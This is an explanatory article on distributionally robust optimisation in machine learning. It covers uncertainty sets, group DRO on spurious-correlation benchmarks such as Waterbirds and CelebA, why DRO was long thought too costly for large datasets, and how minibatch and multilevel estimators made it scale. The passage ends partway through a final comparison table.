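# Distributionally robust optimisation: why it was thought impractical, and when it improves worst-group performance

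## What is distributionally robust optimisation, and how does it differ from ordinary training?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions or training statistical models when the probability distribution of future data isn't known exactly. The usual approach assumes one distribution and looks for the choice with the best average result under it. DRO considers a set of distributions and looks for the choice with the best worst-case average result across the set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

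Machine-learning researchers took up the idea because a model can score very well on average and still fail repeatedly on a small part of the data, where errors barely change the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the example of a model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other. In the training data, words like "never" appear mostly in contradictions. A model can therefore do well by treating such words as a sign of contradiction, but it will then miss contradictions that don't contain them. Researchers call a pattern that predicts the label in most training examples but fails in some groups a spurious correlation.

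### Ordinary training and its robust counterpart

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the formulas below write as $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ on an example $z$ (an input together with its correct label) measures how bad the model's prediction is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters that minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

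$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Ordinary training gives each of the $N$ training examples a weight of $1/N$, so a group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight, whether its losses are high or low.

DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathcal{U}$ stands for the uncertainty set, the collection of possible test distributions against which the model trains. (Kuhn and colleagues use the operations-research name, "ambiguity set".) The inner maximisation holds the parameters fixed and finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that gives the model its highest expected loss. The outer minimisation changes the parameters to reduce that highest loss. An algorithm has to handle both together, because changing the parameters can change which distribution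 is the worst.

How far DRO departs from ERM depends on $\mathcal{U}$, and the interesting choices lie between two extremes. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the distribution of the training data, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains every distribution over the possible data points, the worst one puts all its weight on the point with the highest loss. DRO then becomes classical robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues warn can be too conservative for practical use.

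### The uncertainty sets

The simplest sets change only the weights of the training examples. They replace the equal weights $1/N$ with non-negative weights $q_1, \dots, q_N$ that add up to one, chosen to maximise the weighted loss. Without a further limit, all the weight would go to the example with the highest loss, so these sets also restrict the weights, and they differ in the restriction they impose.

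Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight separately. At level $\alpha$, no example may receive more than $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give it in two equivalent forms:

$$\max_{q:\; q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i) \;=\; \min_{\eta} \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\ell(\theta; z_i) - \eta\big)_+ + \eta \right\}$$

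where $(t)_+$ means $t$ if $t$ is positive and zero otherwise. The worst weights give the full permitted amount to the highest losses until the weight runs out, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Take ten examples, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3. Their average is 0.48, while CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is the average of the worst two, which is 2. The second form swaps the search over $N$ weights for a search over one threshold $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, only the loss of 3 lies above the threshold, and the expression gives $(3-1)/2 + 1 = 2$ again. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average.

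CVaR also bounds the training loss of groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, spreading all the weight evenly over it stays within the cap, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. The drawback is that the bound covers every set of examples that large, including sets of hard or mislabelled examples that don't form a meaningful group.

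The chi-squared ball limits the weights jointly instead of one at a time. In the version of Levy and colleagues, it contains all weightings that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (N q_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$$

Here $N q_i$ is the factor by which the weight of example $i$ has grown or shrunk. The left-hand side is zero when the weights are equal, and because of the square it grows quickly as they move away from equality. (Kuhn and colleagues define the divergence without the factor ½, so their radius for the same ball is twice as large.) For example, putting all the weight evenly on one tenth of the data multiplies those weights by ten and sets the others to zero, which makes the left-hand side 4.5. The ball therefore contains this distribution only if $\rho$ is at least 4.5. DRO over a set like this is called divergence-ball DRO, where a divergence is a statistical measure of how far one distribution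 lies from another. It needs no group labels, and it cannot add examples that are absent from the training data.

The Wasserstein ball does allow new examples, because it measures the distance between two distributions by the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to moving sand between two piles. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a ball of radius zero gives ERM and a very large one gives classical robust optimisation.

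Mixtures of groups demand more from whoever trains the model, because somebody first has to divide the data into groups. Usually there is one group for each combination of label and attribute, such as blond-haired men. If $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are the distributions of the $m$ groups, the uncertainty set of group DRO is every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

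Sagawa and colleagues prefer this set because a general ball around the training data can contain distributions that will never occur, and preparing for them makes a model too pessimistic. Groups that reflect a known spurious correlation restrict the set to shifts that might really happen. However, their method needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time.

The maximum over this infinite set is easy to find. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss in group $g$. The loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Setting $q_g = 1$ for the group with the largest loss reaches that limit exactly. So the worst mixture is always a single group (or, where groups tie, may as well be one), and group DRO comes down to

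$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The loss is linear in the group weights, so its maximum over this set is reached at a corner, where all the weight is on one group. The maximum is therefore the loss of the worst group, and it does not depend on group sizes. As training lowers that group's loss, another group can become the worst, and at the solution several groups often tie for the highest loss.

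### Two models and two verdicts

Suppose we have to choose between two models. One group makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%. Each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as a loss of 0.

| Model | Error in the large group | Error in the small group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 40% |
| B | 6% | 15% | 6.9% | 15% |

The average error rate is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 40 = 5.8$ per cent for A and $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 15 = 6.9$ per cent for B. A is therefore better under ERM, but B is better under group DRO because its worst-group error rate is 15 per cent rather than 40. Choosing B over A adds four errors per hundred cases in the large group and removes twenty-five per hundred in the small one.

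Both verdicts are reasonable. If the small group's share of the test data is $s$, then A's error is $2 + 38s$ per cent and B's is $6 + 9s$ per cent. These are equal at $s = 4/29$, or about 14%. As long as the test data keep the 90/10 split, A makes fewer errors overall. B is the sensible choice if the small group's share might rise above 14%, or if errors in that group matter in their own right, as they do when the groups are made up of people.

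CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ ranks the models in the opposite order from group DRO. Both models err on less than a tenth of the data, so the worst tenth for each model contains all its errors. The CVaR is therefore 58% for A and 69% for B, and A again does better. The ranking could change with a smoother loss than right-or-wrong. The choice of uncertainty set can matter as much as the decision to use DRO.

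### From training loss to test accuracy

In that example, loss and error were the same, but in real training they differ. Accuracy, the share of examples that a model classifies correctly, changes in jumps, so training minimises a smooth loss instead, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With two possible labels, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the correct one both give the right answer, but the losses are about 0.67 and 0.01. DRO also uses the loss, but researchers mostly report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

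The second complication is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and on new ones. This gap can vary from group to group. Group DRO directly lowers only training loss in the worst group, so a wide gap in that group can cancel the benefit.

Regularisation is any measure that restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form, the L2 penalty, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the model fits the data perfectly. Choosing the penalty strength and the stopping point is called model selection, and is normally done by checking performance on a validation set not used for fitting.

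### The four standard benchmarks

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, study four common benchmark datasets for worst-group accuracy. In each dataset, an attribute irrelevant to the task predicts the label well in the training data.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
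|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |
| CivilComments (coarse groups) | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no such mention (4.7%) |

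Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Idrissi and colleagues print the same four counts but appear to have swapped the labels for bird and background.) In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would contain too few birds for a reliable measurement. To report average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions. They acknowledge that in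 an ordinary application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so guessing "not blond" for any man is nearly always correct. There are only 1,387 blond men, compared with 22,880 blond women, 71,629 other women and 66,874 other men.

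In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Combining this attribute with the three labels gives six groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs with one of these words and 30.0% of the pairs without. The words are therefore a strong shortcut for predicting contradiction, but only about 7% of all pairs contain one.

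CivilComments is the messiest of the four. It contains comments on online articles, each labelled as toxic or not by a majority vote of at least ten crowdworkers. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, includes a version that records which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives sixteen groups. These groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group.

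The groups are split by label because two identities could have the same overall accuracy even if the errors for one were harmless comments flagged as toxic and the errors for the other were toxic comments let through. To train group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues use the coarser division in the table, which asks only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities and so gives four groups that don't overlap. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. A low worst-group loss over those four groups does not guarantee a low loss on each of the sixteen.

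### Whether it can run, and whether it helps

DRO raises two separate questions on data like these. The first is whether an algorithm can solve the minimax problem on a large training set with a reasonable amount of computation, given that the inner maximum makes estimates from small samples biased. The second is whether the resulting model is more accurate on its worst group, on new data, than a model from ordinary training. Solving the minimax problem efficiently does not guarantee better worst-group accuracy. An algorithm can find the lowest possible worst-case training loss quickly and exactly, and the model can still be no more accurate on new images of waterbirds in a forest than one from ordinary training.

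## Why was it thought too expensive for large datasets?

In operations research, where DRO began, optimising for the worst case often made a problem easier to solve. The usual alternative there is to minimise an expected cost under a known continuous distribution, which requires evaluating an integral over many dimensions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that this integral can be intractable even for a simple cost function and a uniform distribution, while the robust version of the same problem can often be solved efficiently. In machine learning, the usual alternative is ERM, which minimises an average over training examples. There is a method for minimising an average that takes very little computation, but it doesn't carry over to the worst case that DRO minimises.

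### From inventories to conic programs

Scarf's newsvendor problem had one uncertain quantity, the demand for a product. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, treat many uncertain quantities at once and allow for doubt about the shape, mean and covariance matrix of their distribution (the covariance matrix is a table of how each pair of quantities varies together).

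Problems of this type typically become semidefinite programs, which are convex optimisation problems whose unknowns include a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Their size depends on the number of uncertain quantities and hardly at all on the number of observations, because a mean and a covariance matrix summarise the data. The matrix has 1,275 distinct entries for a portfolio of 50 assets, but would have about 1.1 billion for the text classifier discussed below, which has 47,236 features.

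With divergence balls, the optimisation problem grows with the data. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, discussion paper 2011, journal article 2013) starts from a fixed list of scenarios and their historical frequencies. It protects a decision against every set of scenario probabilities within a given divergence of those frequencies. The paper also requires the robust problem to be tractable, meaning solvable in polynomial time, and shows that the chi-squared ball meets this requirement because it leads to a conic quadratic program.

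In machine learning, each training example becomes its own scenario. For the chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$ defined in the previous section, duality replaces the search over $N$ weights with a search over two numbers:

$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i) \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0,\;\eta} \left\{ \left(\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\lambda + \eta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big(\ell(\theta; z_i) - \eta\big)_+^2}{2\lambda} \right\}$$

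Here $\eta$ is a threshold, as in the CVaR formula, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving the weights away from equality. (At $\lambda = 0$ the last term counts as infinite if any loss exceeds $\eta$.) The conic form gives each term of the sum its own variable $t_i$ and adds the constraint $(\ell(\theta; z_i) - \eta)_+^2 \le 2\lambda t_i$. So $N$ examples add $N$ variables and $N$ cone constraints, which the solver has to hold all at once.

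The Wasserstein ball looked worse still. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the best existing methods as global optimisation techniques that "quickly become computationally excruciating", with no guarantee of finding the optimum. Their own contribution was to show that, for a ball of radius $r$ and a suitable loss, the worst case equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sup_{z}\Big( \ell(\theta; z) - \lambda \lVert z - z_i \rVert \Big) \right\}$$

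For each training example $z_i$, the method searches for the new position $z$ that maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance from $z_i$. If the loss is the maximum of $K$ concave functions of $z$, each search becomes $K$ groups of convex constraints. With 1.2 million examples and $K = 2$, there are 2.4 million groups.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could fairly say that their program is not much harder to solve than the ordinary sample-average problem with the same kind of solver. In some special cases the program reduces to the average loss plus a penalty, which takes about as much computation as regularised ERM. But the loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, generally doesn't have the structure that their theorem needs. And people who train models on millions of examples don't use a conic solver even for the sample-average problem.

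In a small experiment in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi (2016) used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to solve the dual form of a divergence-ball problem with 2,000 artificial examples and 500 features. Gurobi found accurate solutions, but they report that it scaled relatively poorly with the number of examples and features.

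### Why small batches give the wrong answer

People use stochastic gradient descent instead. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, so training repeatedly moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient of the average loss requires all $N$ examples, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it with the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch. The estimate from any one batch may be inaccurate, but it is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches is the true gradient, and the errors tend to cancel over many steps. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues note that getting within $\epsilon$ of the lowest average loss takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, whatever the size of the dataset.

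The same test can be applied to a worst-case objective, such as CVaR at $\alpha = 1/4$, using four examples with losses 0, 0, 0 and 1. The worst quarter of the data is the single example with loss 1, so the true CVaR is 1. Suppose we estimate it from batches of two, drawn with replacement. The cap on each example's weight is then $1/(\alpha n) = 2$. Since the weights sum to 1, the cap has no effect, and the CVaR of a batch is its higher loss.

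| Batch of two | Probability | Batch mean | Batch CVaR | CVaR formula with $\eta$ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses of 0 | 9/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 6/16 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two losses of 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value | | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| True value in the data | | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

On average, the batch mean is correct, but the batch CVaR is less than half of what it should be. More than half of the batches don't contain the bad example, and the batches that do can't compensate because a batch CVaR can't exceed 1.

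Larger batches reduce the error but don't remove it. In a batch of ten the cap is 0.4, so the bad example has to appear three times before it can take all the weight. It is absent from 5.6% of batches (CVaR 0), appears once in 18.8% (CVaR 0.4), twice in 28.2% (CVaR 0.8), and three or more times in 47.4% (CVaR 1). The expected value is about 0.77. Drawing more batches of the same size doesn't reduce the error, because the average over a million batches of two would still be about 0.44.

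The gradients have the same problem. When every loss in a batch is zero, the training step uses an example that the model already handles perfectly. Over many steps, training then minimises the average batch CVaR, which is a different function from the CVaR of the data and may have its minimum at different model parameters.

The last column of the table suggests why the estimate is biased. The CVaR formula contains a minimum over the threshold $\eta$. With one threshold for all batches (0 happens to be optimal for these data), the formula is an ordinary average, so the estimate is unbiased, though noisier. Computing the CVaR of each batch separately chooses the best threshold for each batch, and the average of these minima can't exceed the minimum for one shared threshold. The bias is therefore always towards underestimating the worst case.

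This also suggests training $\eta$ alongside the other parameters for CVaR. Stochastic gradients then work as they do for ERM. Levy and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, regardless of $N$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that is a hundred times as many as ERM needs, which is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive. The claim that DRO could not scale was therefore never quite true of CVaR, although the chi-squared constraint was harder to handle.

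### The early remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to stop sampling and, at every step, to compute the loss on all $N$ examples, find the worst weights exactly, and take the gradient of the weighted loss. This works for any of the reweighting sets and needs about as many steps as ERM, but each step requires $N$ gradient evaluations instead of one. For the chi-squared ball, finding the weights adds on the order of $N \log N$ operations per step, according to *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega, 2018).

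A second idea was to run stochastic gradient descent on the dual formula for the chi-squared ball, with $\lambda$ and $\eta$ as extra parameters, since the same approach works for CVaR. The formula is a sum over examples, so its stochastic gradients are unbiased. But $\lambda$ is in the denominator, so when it is small, a single sampled example can move the parameters far from where they should be. An example whose loss exceeds the threshold by 1 contributes $1/(2\lambda^2)$ to the size of the gradient for $\lambda$, which is 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$, 50 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 5,000 when $\lambda = 0.01$.

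Small values of $\lambda$ aren't exotic. Solving for the best $\lambda$ at a given threshold gives

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\rho+1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell(\theta; z_i)-\eta\big)_+^2}$$

so the price falls as the losses above the threshold get smaller, as they do when a model fits its data well. It also falls when the ball is large. In the example with losses 0, 0, 0 and 1, any radius above 1.5 allows all the weight to go to the bad example with room to spare, and the optimal $\lambda$ is exactly zero.

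Namkoong and Duchi report that stochastic gradient descent on this dual failed in their simulations, even when they kept $\lambda$ above a slowly shrinking lower limit. They left the simulations out of the paper "because they are a bit boring". An anonymous conference reviewer of *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* asked for a dataset that shows the failure, but the published experiments don't include one. Ghosh and colleagues later wrote that $\lambda$ was likely to approach zero in their experiments. The algebra makes the instability plausible, but there is little published evidence of how often it ruins training.

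Namkoong and Duchi proposed to keep the weights explicitly. Their primal-dual method stores one weight for every training example and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one example at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Divide its loss by that probability, and count the loss of every other example as zero. On average this gives the correct list of losses.
3. Use the estimate to raise the weight of the drawn example, and move the weights back inside the chi-squared ball if they have left it.
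4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the drawn example.

This avoids the bias of small batches because it keeps weights for the whole dataset from one step to the next. Done naively, steps 1 and 3 would process all $N$ weights. Namkoong and Duchi store the weights in a balanced search tree with partial sums at each branch, so the work grows only logarithmically with $N$. They tested the method on recognising corporate news in a set of 723,969 Reuters documents with 47,236 features. The method quickly came within about 2% of the optimal robust loss, although full-batch gradient descent eventually reached a lower loss.

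Their abstract says that DRO comes "at little extra cost" compared with ERM, but their guarantee assumes a radius of $c/N$ for some constant $c$, so the ball shrinks as the dataset grows. In the Reuters experiment $c$ was 50, which makes the radius about 0.00007. If a group made up 10% of those documents, no distribution in the ball could raise its share above about 10.35%. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that a shrinking ball protects against chance variation in a finite sample, while protection against a real change between training and test data needs a radius that stays fixed.

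With a fixed radius $\rho$, the number of gradient evaluations again grows with the number of examples $N$. Levy and colleagues put it on the order of $(1+\rho N)/\epsilon^2$. The table shows the results of their formulas for 1.2 million examples and an accuracy of $\epsilon = 0.1$. Constants are left out, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Method | Order of gradient evaluations | $N$ = 1.2 million, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 |
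|---|---|---|
| ERM, stochastic gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, stochastic gradients on the dual | $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | 10,000 |
| Any reweighting set, full-batch subgradients | $N/\epsilon^2$ | 120 million |
| Chi-squared ball of radius $1/N$, primal-dual | $(1+\rho N)/\epsilon^2$ | 200 |
| Chi-squared ball of radius 4.5, primal-dual | $(1+\rho N)/\epsilon^2$ | 540 million |

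At a radius of 4.5, the value from the previous section's example, the primal-dual method has a worse guarantee than using the full dataset at every step. These are worst-case guarantees for convex losses, and a method may do better in practice, but they gave people little reason to try DRO on a large problem.

Ghosh and colleagues tried a compromise in 2018. They computed the worst weights within a small random subset, accepted the resulting bias, and enlarged the subset geometrically during training. They sampled without replacement, which makes the bias fall faster. With the four losses from before, a batch of four drawn with replacement gives an expected CVaR of only 0.68, whereas four drawn without replacement are the whole dataset and give exactly 1. The early steps take little compute, but the amount grows with the subset. A subset that began at 1,000 examples and doubled at each step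 would exceed a dataset of 1.2 million after eleven steps, after which the method is full-batch gradient descent. Their analysis also covers only strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

### What researchers wrote about scalability

The complaints changed over the years. In 2015, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn addressed the belief that problems with Wasserstein sets were harder than their non-robust counterparts, and responded with a convex program. A year later, Namkoong and Duchi started from a convex formulation and objected that stochastic gradients failed on it. In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that current approaches "do not scale well" because those approaches worked on the entire dataset. Levy and colleagues made the broadest complaint in 2020. They wrote that DRO had made a substantial impact in operations research, but that "a lack of scalable optimization methods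 has hindered its adoption" in ordinary machine learning. They called computation that grows in proportion to the number of examples or parameters prohibitive for large applications.

All of these statements introduce papers that offer faster algorithms, so their writers had some reason to stress how slow the old ones were. The papers support their claims about computation with formulas, but they offer much less evidence about why practitioners stayed away. None of them reports asking practitioners or documents projects that gave up on DRO because it needed too much computation. The computation required was clearly an obstacle, but it is harder to tell whether it was the main one, because people had other reasons to hesitate.

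### Objections that a faster algorithm does not answer

Ben-Tal and colleagues choose the size of the uncertainty set statistically, making the ball just large enough to contain the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. For the chi-squared ball with five scenarios, their formula gives a radius of about 0.005 on the scale used here with 1,000 observations, and 0.00005 with 100,000. This is sensible if the concern is that the sample misrepresents the current distribution. But the radius doesn't measure how far a future distribution might differ, and collecting more current data doesn't help with that.

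For Wasserstein balls, by contrast, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found the theoretical radius too conservative. They advise choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which adds computation because the problem must be solved repeatedly on different parts or resamples of the data. Testing ten radii with five-fold cross-validation, for example, requires fifty solutions. If the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, the procedure picks the radius that works best when the distribution stays the same.

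The other worry is that a wide uncertainty set can make the solution too pessimistic. A reviewer of Namkoong and Duchi's paper concluded from the plots that ERM "clearly outperforms" the robust solution in both error and loss.

In 2018, Hu and colleagues proved that, for classification, divergence-ball DRO with a fixed radius tends to give a classifier that fits the training distribution, much as ERM would. When the loss only counts errors, the worst-case weighting moves as much weight as the ball allows from correct answers to wrong ones, so the worst-case loss depends only on how many answers are wrong. The model that makes fewer errors on average therefore also has the lower worst-case loss, unless the ball is so wide that the worst case is total failure for both models. This is why CVaR preferred model A to model B in the previous section. A faster solver for the same problem would still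 produce the same classifier. Hu and colleagues blame the breadth of the uncertainty set as well as the loss, and they propose narrower sets that build in assumptions about how the data might shift.

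## What made it cheap enough to run at scale?

Two separate advances reduced the compute that DRO needs. For CVaR and chi-squared balls, Levy and colleagues showed in 2020 that training on small batches works. The batches underestimate the worst case, but the size of the error depends on the batch size, not the dataset size. For group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues published an algorithm in 2019 that keeps only one weight per group, so a training step takes barely longer than in ERM.

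### Small batches and their bias

The simplest method Levy and colleagues study also worked best in their experiments. Each training step draws a random batch of $n$ examples, computes their losses, finds the worst-case weights within the batch, and updates the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ and a batch of 500, this means a weight of 1/50 on each of the 50 highest losses and zero on the rest. Finding the weights takes little time compared with computing the losses and gradients. The method adds three lines to an ordinary training loop in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

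Write $F(\theta)$ for the robust loss on the whole dataset, and $\bar F_n(\theta)$ for the robust loss within a batch, averaged over all possible batches of size $n$. Training on batches minimises $\bar F_n$, which never exceeds $F$ because of the bias. This is good enough if the two functions are close. Suppose that the gap between them is at most $\delta$ everywhere, that $\hat\theta$ minimises $\bar F_n$, and that $\theta^*$ minimises $F$. Then

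$$F(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \bar F_n(\hat\theta) + \delta \;\le\; \bar F_n(\theta^*) + \delta \;\le\; F(\theta^*) + \delta$$

so the model from batch training has a robust loss at most $\delta$ above the best possible one.

For CVaR with losses between 0 and $B$, the gap is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. A batch contains on average $\alpha n$ examples from the worst fraction of the data, give or take about $\sqrt{\alpha n}$. If it contains fewer than $\alpha n$, easier examples fill the remaining places and lower the batch CVaR. Batches with more than $\alpha n$ don't offset this, because only $\alpha n$ examples count. The typical shortfall is therefore about $\sqrt{\alpha n}$ of the $\alpha n$ places, which is a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$.

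The effect of a vacant place depends on the losses just below the cutoff. The table shows how much a batch underestimates CVaR on average at $\alpha = 1/4$, for two distributions of losses. In the first, a quarter of the examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, as in the previous section's example (true CVaR 1). In the second, the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (true CVaR 0.875).

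| Batch size | Losses of 0 or 1 only | Losses spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.152 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.0004 |

When losses are evenly spread, the replacements are nearly as bad as the examples they replace. Levy and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks like $1/n$ whenever the losses don't jump at the cutoff, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general.

The chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$ behaves much like CVaR, with a gap of order $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n / n}$. The gap shrinks faster in a penalised version, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the chi-squared divergence from the weighted loss instead of capping the divergence. Its gap is of order $B^2/(\lambda n)$, even when the losses jump. None of these expressions contains $N$, so a batch size large enough for ten thousand examples is also large enough for a billion.

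A batch needs on the order of $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ examples to bring the gap for CVaR down to $\epsilon$ when $B = 1$. Stochastic gradient descent takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, for a total of about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^4)$ gradient evaluations. At $\alpha = \epsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 steps with batches of 1,000, or 100,000 evaluations. The same 100 steps with full batches of 1.2 million examples would take 120 million.

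Larger batches give less noisy gradients, which can also reduce the number of steps when combined with Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum. If the losses are smooth functions of the parameters and don't jump at the cutoff, the total falls to about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$.

### Removing the bias with occasional large batches

The multilevel Monte Carlo estimator reaches $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ without those extra conditions (up to logarithmic factors). It gives the same average gradient as a very large batch but rarely has to draw one. Starting from a small base size $n_0$, each training step does the following:

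1. Pick a batch size at random from $2n_0$, $4n_0$, $8n_0$ and so on up to a limit $n$, with each size half as likely as the one before (except the last, which is as likely as the one before it).
2. Compute the robust gradient on the first $n_0$ examples of the batch.
3. Compute the robust gradient on the whole batch, and subtract the average of the robust gradients on its two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of the batch size from step 1, and add the result to the gradient from step 2.

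The difference in step 3 estimates how much the bias falls when the batch size doubles, and dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely each batch size is drawn. The same sum works for the CVaR itself, where it is easier to follow. With the losses 0, 0, 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 1/4$, the average CVaR of a batch of one is 0.250. Doubling the batch to two adds 0.188, and doubling again to four adds 0.246. The total is 0.684, which is the average CVaR of a batch of four.

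The saving grows with the batch-size limit. With $n_0 = 10$ and a limit of 10,240, the estimator has the same bias as a batch of 10,240 but uses only 110 examples per step on average. However, the division in step 4 multiplies the correction from the largest batch by 512. The differences shrink fast enough with batch size to keep the variance under control for CVaR and the penalised chi-squared loss, but not for the chi-squared ball with a hard limit.

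Levy and colleagues therefore return to training $\lambda$ alongside the model, the approach that failed for Namkoong and Duchi when $\lambda$ came close to zero. They keep $\lambda$ between $\epsilon/(2\rho)$ and $B/\rho$, and prove that the lower limit raises the final robust loss by at most $\epsilon/2$. They then split this range into intervals, each with an upper end twice its lower end, train a separate model with $\lambda$ restricted to each interval, and keep the best one. Within an interval, the gradients for $\lambda$ can't vary wildly in size, so a single step size suits the whole run. At $\rho = 4.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the range runs from 0.011 to 0.22, and five intervals cover it. The total computation is of order $\rho/\epsilon^3$, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ for training on the whole range at once.

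The table compares the orders of gradient evaluations, again without constants and logarithms, for 1.2 million examples and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Objective | Earlier methods | Levy and colleagues | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$: 10,000 | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$: 1,000 | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$: 1,000 |
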